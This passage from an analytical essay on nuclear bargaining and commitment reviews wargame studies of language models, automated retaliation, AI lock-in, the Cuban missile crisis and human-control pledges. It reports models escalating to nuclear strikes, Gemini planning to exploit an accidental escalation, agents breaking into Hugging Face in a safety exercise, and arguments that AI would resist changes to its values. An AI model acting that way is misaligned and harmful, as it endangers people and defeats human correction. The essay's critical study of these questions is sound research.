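The game's rules partly explain the lack of concessions. A side that chose a milder action than its rival lost territory. In the common crisis, war leaves both sides at −40, but Payne's game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn. A side that launched alone could win. Several scenarios also stated that backing down would cost a side allies or encourage new challengers. Historians and political scientists disagree about how far that is true of real states, but it was a premise of those scenarios. Even so, the models did not make even the smallest symbolic concession in 21 games, which Payne calls puzzling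 and somewhat alarming.

Models may also have learned to escalate from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that the classic texts on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. To make their threats believable, governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn about the threats but not the doubts. Panda and Reddie say this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, a model's Schelling-like reasoning is not independent evidence for his theory, because the model may be reproducing his arguments from its training data.

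### What deadlines changed

Twelve of the games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40. The deadline made a great difference to GPT-5.2:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use | 17% | 100% |

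In one game, the side that held more territory after turn 15 would win the right to mine a region's rare minerals, and the loser would get nothing. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won. Game theory uses the same backward reasoning, which starts from the last turn, when a rival can no longer retaliate and a reputation for restraint has no further use.

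GPT-5.2's earlier restraint also misled its rivals. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

The deadline may not have been the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one scenario, Payne told the models that the loser's government would be destroyed. In another, he told them that the side that struck first would probably survive. Higher stakes raise a side's critical risk with or without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

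### Does credibility speed up escalation?

Payne also claims that when both sides were highly credible, they escalated faster instead of deterring each other. He bases this on the three games in which a model played itself:

| Players | Credibility of both sides | Scenario | First nuclear move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | High | Rising power against declining power | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
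| GPT-5.2 | High | Test of alliance leadership | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini | Low | Race for minerals | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

These games don't support the claim. The two copies of Gemini had low credibility and made a nuclear move soonest. The two copies of GPT-5.2 had high credibility, but in 40 turns neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. One game per model, each with a different scenario, can't isolate the effect of credibility.

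Payne's ratings also measure a model's reputation for doing what it said it would do, which differs from the credibility of its threats. GPT-5.2 earned such a reputation, but in games without a deadline its statements mostly signalled restraint, which its rivals treated as credible and exploited. Even a well-supported link between credibility and escalation wouldn't refute Schelling, since two sides can make credible commitments that conflict.

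### Accidents in the game

When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. This rule resembles the loose gravel under Schelling's climbers. Only the model that had made the move was told that the change was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne's prompts raised the possibility. In one game, Gemini planned to exploit an accident because it made Gemini look more reckless than it was.

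Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other, and the game turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war. Payne explains this in his main text but wrongly states in four footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose it. In another footnote, he quotes turn 16 of Gemini's game against itself, but his table lists that game as lasting only nine turns.

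A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make actions more extreme and that Payne included the resulting actions in his totals for each model. This is a fair criticism of the figures for all-out war, but it matters less for Payne's wider finding that models were ready to use nuclear weapons, since launching several tactical strikes is not a cautious choice.

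The post also criticizes news reports that models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, noting that even the most aggressive model used them in no more than 11 per cent of its moves. Both figures can be right, because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the players many chances to use nuclear weapons. If each of two players used one on 2 per cent of turns, with each decision independent of the others, about 48 per cent of 16-turn games would include at least one nuclear attack.

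### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, based on about 380,000 answers from eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, 76 of which concerned a crisis or conflict. In those 76, the model chose whether to advise a nuclear-armed country to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

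The models chose a nuclear option in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers about crises, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it. Gemini chose not to escalate at all in 58 per cent of its answers, so models can avoid escalating when the rules don't reward the more extreme action.

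The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, with rates ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An agent that ran a copy of a rival's model once to predict the rival's choice could easily get the wrong answer. This instability also makes Payne's results less certain, because they come from only 21 games across seven scenarios.

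Changing which country the model advised had a larger effect than adding alarming language. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear options was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's share by only 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed far more between Payne's two kinds of game, which suggests that mentioning a threat to survival was not enough to cause that change.

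The benchmark has no opponent, so it measures how readily models recommend threats but not whether they back down when threatened. The multiple-choice format also excludes most bargaining. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed to cooperate if certain conditions were met. Models limited to the original options may therefore look less cooperative than they are.

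Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues asked people the same questions as the models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) comes closer to a human comparison, giving six models and a group of business students the same four geopolitical simulations. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

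### Other set-ups and newer models

Payne's earlier work shows how much the results depend on the experiment's design. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match a rival's move or escalate. Across three geopolitical scenarios in English, they chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions. In a scenario about strategy in a sports championship, they took the equivalent gamble 85.6 per cent of the time when facing a loss. Payne concluded that the language of diplomacy had made the models more cautious, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the 21 games he published a few months later.

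*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests using such simulations to map how a crisis might escalate rather than to predict what will happen. That is a more realistic aim, but a game that rewards the more extreme action will still overstate the number of ways a crisis could lead to war.

Newer versions have since replaced all three models in Payne's game, and at least GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick in the benchmark also have successors. Tests of somewhat later models don't suggest that each new version is more cautious. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) ran the same scenarios 30 times in each of several languages. In the "balanced" scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93 per cent of the English runs but only 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. Claude Opus 4.6,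 from the same company, never launched in either language. In a "desperate" scenario, Opus launched in 90 per cent of the English runs, so whether it launched depended on the scenario, much as GPT-5.2's restraint had depended on its situation.

Models can sound far more cautious when they forecast what human leaders will do. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about a real conflict after damage to Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. The models tended to judge a nuclear detonation highly unlikely but nuclear threats plausible. Sonnet 4.6 said that using a nuclear weapon would guarantee total destruction, yet it usually launched one in the English version of the balanced scenario.

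## Lock-in and release: whether a hostile commitment can be undone

The models in Payne's games never made a concession, although nothing bound them to fight, whereas governments that have bound themselves sometimes get out of the commitment. Release is any way a side can abandon a commitment without suffering the full penalty for breaking it. How difficult release is depends on what holds the commitment in place, which may be a leader who would rather fight than retreat, an institution that keeps a policy after the reason for it has gone, or a machine that nobody can tell to stop.

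### What keeps a commitment in place

Part of the penalty that locks a leader in is personal, so his successor doesn't inherit it. Suppose A's leader would lose 45 by backing down, 30 because voters would punish him for breaking his word and 15 because A's reputation abroad would suffer. He would rather fight, since he would lose only 40 that way. A successor who never made the promise would lose only the 15 by backing down, and would do so rather than accept more than a 50 per cent risk of war. But few crises last long enough for a change of leader. If fighting has started, the new leader may also have to account for soldiers' deaths.

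An institution can keep a hostile commitment even if nobody in it prefers war. In 1959 the United States agreed to station 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey. By 1961 the missiles had little military value, because an attacker could easily destroy them in the open and American submarines would soon do the same job better. Kennedy's officials considered cancelling them that year but decided against it, partly because Khrushchev had just taken a hard line at a summit in Vienna and cancelling might have looked weak. Turkey also wanted to keep the missiles.

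A machine has no reputation to protect. It keeps running because its designers left out an override, because orders can't reach it, or because the people who could switch it off don't want to. Some writers expect advanced AI to add another obstacle. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that an AI would naturally resist any change to its values, because the change would work against the values it already had. This argument relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. The dispute matters less for automated retaliation, because a government that wants a convincing threat may deliberately build a machine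 that ignores later orders.

### Two machines that keep each other running

Suppose A and B each hold a territory worth 10 a year, and each has a machine that answers any challenge with war. Each machine has a 1 per cent chance a year of a false trigger. The machines are linked, because an attack by one sets off the other, so either mistake starts a war. If only one side has a machine, it takes the other's territory as well, since the other would rather concede than fight. The expected payoffs for one year, with A's first, are:

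| | B's machine on | B's machine off |
|---|---|---|
| A's machine on | 9.0, 9.0 | 19.4, −0.4 |
| A's machine off | −0.4, 19.4 | 10, 10 |

A and B are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both would be better off if both machines were off, but each gets more by leaving its own on, whatever the other does.

Only very unreliable machines would change this. If B's machine stays on, A gains by switching off only when the yearly chance of a false trigger is above 20 per cent, A's critical risk. At 19 per cent, each side can expect −7.2 a year, compared with 10 if both switched off, but neither can do better by switching off alone.

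The danger also accumulates. If the false triggers are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 45 per cent.

A single machine would have a 26 per cent chance over the same period. With two, the chance passes 50 per cent in the 35th year. No government has to make a new decision in any of those years, and each year's risk of 2 per cent may look tolerable to the officials who renew the budget. If better engineering cut each machine's chance of a false trigger to 0.1 per cent a year, the 30-year risk for the pair would fall to about 6 per cent. If both machines tended to make the same mistake at the same time, the combined risk would be lower than if their errors were independent, but at least as high as for one machine.

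British surveys reported in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) give some support to the idea that automated threats harden attitudes on the other side. Members of the public who read about an automated nuclear threat were more supportive of military spending, and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, than those who read about a vague threat. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because the automated threat was explicitly nuclear and the vague one wasn't.

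### Permanent retaliation or forgiveness

When a machine stops retaliating matters as much as when it starts. Suppose two countries can attack each other's computer networks every week. As in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 3 a week if both hold back and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5. Each country leaves its response to a machine, and in 2 per cent of weeks one of the machines mistakes an ordinary fault for an attack.

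Under a rule of permanent retaliation, the first attack starts endless attacks by both machines, while under a forgiving rule both attack for two weeks and then stop. Either rule deters a deliberate attack, because the attacker gains 2 in the first week and then loses 2 in every week of retaliation. But with permanent retaliation, there is a 65 per cent chance that a false alarm will have locked the countries into endless attacks within a year, whereas with the forgiving rule, false alarms lead them to spend only about 4 per cent of their weeks fighting.

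Forgiveness fails if each machine treats the other's response as a new attack, because one two-week exchange would then lead straight into the next. A fixed response may also be too small to deter an attack. If the first attack could steal secrets that made it worth 10 instead of 5, the retaliation would have to last four weeks instead of two. A rule about when to stop also does little good if the first response is a nuclear war.

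### Could advanced AI make lock-in last?

Until now, hostile commitments have usually ended because the people and governments behind them didn't last. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this limit. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They use "lock-in" for any important feature of the future that was uncertain and has become very likely to last, not just for commitments in a crisis.

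Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution with AI and the backing of most of the world's economic and military powers could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. It could record those goals in enormous detail, perhaps as an AI mind that could judge new situations, and preserve the record almost indefinitely with error correction and copies in many places. AI systems that shared the goals could replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise disobey, retire or stage a coup. If some of these systems drifted from the original goals as they learned, the institution could reset them, have unchanged copies supervise them, or take a majority vote among many. Its economic and military backing would let it stop anyone else from overthrowing it.

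Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in is possible. They think the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption are solid, but they can't rule out every source of drift. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the goals its designers intend, though they argue that an institution facing no competition could use slow and expensive methods to solve this problem. If nobody solves it in time, they expect AI systems with the wrong goals to take control, and that would not restore ordinary human politics.

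The condition about world power matters most for a hostile commitment. Two rivals with automated threats don't dominate the world, and either could destroy or sabotage the other's system. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other states defeated it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that the existing distribution of power could last without a single ruler if defence became permanently easier than attack. But a threat to seize territory would then have little force, so this would preserve borders better than it would preserve hostile threats.

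Progress in AI may make lasting commitments harder to keep. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems would not help it trample on other states. Even a system that kept the guarantee might help build a successor that didn't, so each system would have to refuse to build a successor without the same guarantee. Steering even one AI system reliably is already hard. This method would also suppress the ability to change a system's goals, an ability many researchers regard as necessary for preventing accidents.

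Lock-in could also happen without any government choosing it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) mathematically modelled populations that use AI frequently and found a risk that values would stop changing if developers didn't adapt the AI to new values. Their model concerns social norms rather than military threats.

The same technology might help rivals make peace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments of indefinite length. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that states with different values could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise. Such a system would act as the sheriff that Fearon's two gunslingers lack. But the states would have to agree on its instructions before they could trust it, and mistakes in those instructions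 would be as hard to remove as the system itself.

### Ways out

Most commitments leave some room to retreat. In "An Essay on Bargaining", Schelling advised that if a rival is ready to concede, the bargainer should help him find a loophole in his pledge so that he can concede without breaking it. The bargainer has to give up some credit for winning, because the rival won't concede if everyone can see he has been beaten.

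New information can serve the same purpose, since voters in experiments punished a president less when he said it had changed his mind. A mediator helps because a leader who can't be seen to obey his rival may be able to accept the same request from the United Nations. The mediator can also propose a deal that each side would accept but neither dares to suggest.

An expiry date or a notice period lets a commitment end without anyone breaking it. The American defence treaty with Chiang Kai-shek's government allowed either party to withdraw with a year's notice. President Carter gave notice in December 1978, when he was about to recognize the government in Beijing, and the treaty ended a year later. A machine could also switch itself off on a set date. If the two linked machines ran for only one month a year, the chance of a false trigger over 30 years would fall from 45 to about 5 per cent.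 This assumes that mistakes are no more common in that month, which is optimistic if the governments run the machines during crises, when their forces are on alert. A rival that knows the expiry date can also wait for the threat to end.

A secret exchange protects leaders from the audience costs of a compromise. Suppose a compromise is worth 5 to A's leader, but he would lose 20 if the public learned of it. An open compromise is worth 5 − 20 = −15 to him, while a secret one with a 10 per cent chance of leaking is worth 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3. The two agents from the previous sections whose programs are open to inspection could not use this method if the public could also read those programs.

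### The Cuban missile crisis

Both sides had bound themselves in public before the crisis began. Kennedy had issued his warning about Cuba in September, and the Soviet government had warned that an American attack on the island could mean war. On 22 October Kennedy revealed that Soviet missiles were in Cuba, demanded their removal and announced a blockade. Khrushchev replied that he would not order Soviet captains to obey it, although he had already begun to turn back the ships carrying weapons.

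The blockade covered only offensive weapons, and Kennedy used this loophole almost at once. On 25 October the navy let the tanker *Bucharest* continue to Cuba because it plainly wasn't carrying missiles, although Washington had seemed bound to stop every Soviet ship. U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, asked Khrushchev to keep his ships away from the blockade for a while and asked Kennedy to avoid a confrontation. Both agreed, which let Khrushchev hold his ships back at the request of the United Nations instead of on American orders.

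The most dangerous day was 27 October. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without authority from Moscow, killing its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. When another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East, Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles. American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. One member of the crew later recalled that the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo and that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Others who served on the Soviet submarines have disputed that account.

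Four days before the Soviets shot down a U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy's advisers had agreed that American aircraft would respond to any such attack by destroying the missile site responsible. When the plane was shot down, Kennedy told them to wait. A machine with the same instruction would have bombed the site and killed Soviet soldiers while the two governments were close to a settlement. Kennedy could hold back partly because the plan was private and dropping it did not hurt his standing abroad.

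Khrushchev had offered two different deals. In a private letter on 26 October, he suggested that he would remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which also demanded the removal of the American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought the trade was reasonable, but most of his advisers feared that making it publicly would look like selling out an ally under pressure.

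President Kennedy therefore answered Khrushchev's first letter publicly, offering a promise not to invade Cuba, and answered the second in secret. That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, provided Moscow never mentioned the deal. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba on 28 October. When he tried to put the secret trade in writing, Robert Kennedy returned the letter. The United States removed its missiles from Turkey by the end of April 1963.

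Kennedy had prepared another way out in case this failed. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed in 1987 that the president had arranged for U Thant to propose the trade publicly if Washington gave the signal. Kennedy could then have accepted it as a United Nations proposal. He might not have done so, but the plan suggests he didn't consider himself locked in.

How much the secret trade contributed is also uncertain. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, found that Khrushchev decided to withdraw before he heard of the offer. On that evidence, the trade made the retreat easier to bear but didn't cause it. The fear of war was probably more important. Kennedy later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the chance of war had been between one in three and even. To accept such a risk, a government in the common crisis would need to face an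 extra loss of between about 7 and 15 from conceding.

Because Kennedy's promise to withdraw the missiles from Turkey was secret, most people believed for years that Khrushchev had backed down in return for only a promise not to invade Cuba. This made firmness look more effective than it had been. Khrushchev couldn't claim the withdrawal as a success, and his conduct over Cuba was among the complaints against him when his colleagues removed him in 1964.

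Both sides could at least check that the main bargain was being kept. Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of their departing ships, where American aircraft could photograph them.

### Pledges to keep people in control

The crisis ended well partly because people could still stop the next step. Several governments have since promised to preserve that ability. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this principle when they met in Lima in November 2024. India repeated its own version at the United Nations on 19 October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*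 (2026).

American law contains a similar principle. In the annual defence act of December 2024, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy that sets no penalty, and Congress can change it.

Governments have been less willing to accept an international demand. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a 2025 vote on a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but six nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Four of these had already promised human control, but only over the decision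 to fire. Their votes don't necessarily contradict that promise, because the resolution covered the whole command system. Such General Assembly resolutions don't bind states in any case.

Broader talks on autonomous weapons have produced even less. A conference in November 2026 ended with only a promise of further discussions within two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). About 100 countries supported regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

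In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares it to a nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after messages in the Cuban crisis had taken hours to arrive. Such a channel could help a government explain that an attack was an accident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions the nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If such agents broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing might take it for an American attack.

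The two governments had not settled how the channel would work. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they told each other. A call can help only if it comes before the machine has fired and the receiving government believes the explanation, which it may not, since a government that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident.

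Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the two leaders had agreed to involve humans in any military decision and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. If his account is right, this goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, without the details that Bessent gave. The White House had not published its own account when the Polish report *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (RMF24, 2026) appeared. China would have little to enforce in a spoken agreement that the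 American side described in a television interview.

### The price of an exit

An override weakens A's threat but doesn't have to ruin it. Suppose A's override stops the machine three times in four, whether the alarm is real or false, and neither side can change or predict this. If B moves in, its expected payoff is

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5,

so it stays out. If both linked machines have such an override, the chance of war from a false trigger over 30 years falls from 45 to 14 per cent. This is Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, with the uncertainty in the brake instead of the accelerator. The difficulty is that A would always like a better override than the one it admits to, and if B suspects that A has one, the threat fails.

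A safer design would have A's machine stand down automatically if B withdrew from the territory, and only then. B would gain nothing by testing the threat, because ending the retaliation would mean giving up what it had taken, and A wouldn't have to choose between breaking its word and fighting a war. This works for sanctions, a blockade or a slow advance, which A can stop halfway, but not for a ballistic missile, which nobody can recall after launch.

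A state wants its rival to believe that its automatic retaliation system is on if it has threatened to use it, and off if it has promised human control. It can't show either the way Soviet crews could show missiles on a deck, because the rival can't see which software is running.

A promise of human control can still make automated threats less useful. A government must announce such a threat to frighten a rival, but doing so would publicly break its promise and incur whatever penalty voters, allies and other states impose. The promise gives no such protection against a system that a government builds in secret for its own reassurance, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

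It is also unclear what would count as human control. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances, so the decision stayed with people but not always with the president. An officer who has six minutes to approve a computer's recommendation has little control over the decision. In most accounts of Perimeter, an officer in a bunker takes the last step, so the Soviet Union could have made the same promise and kept the system running.
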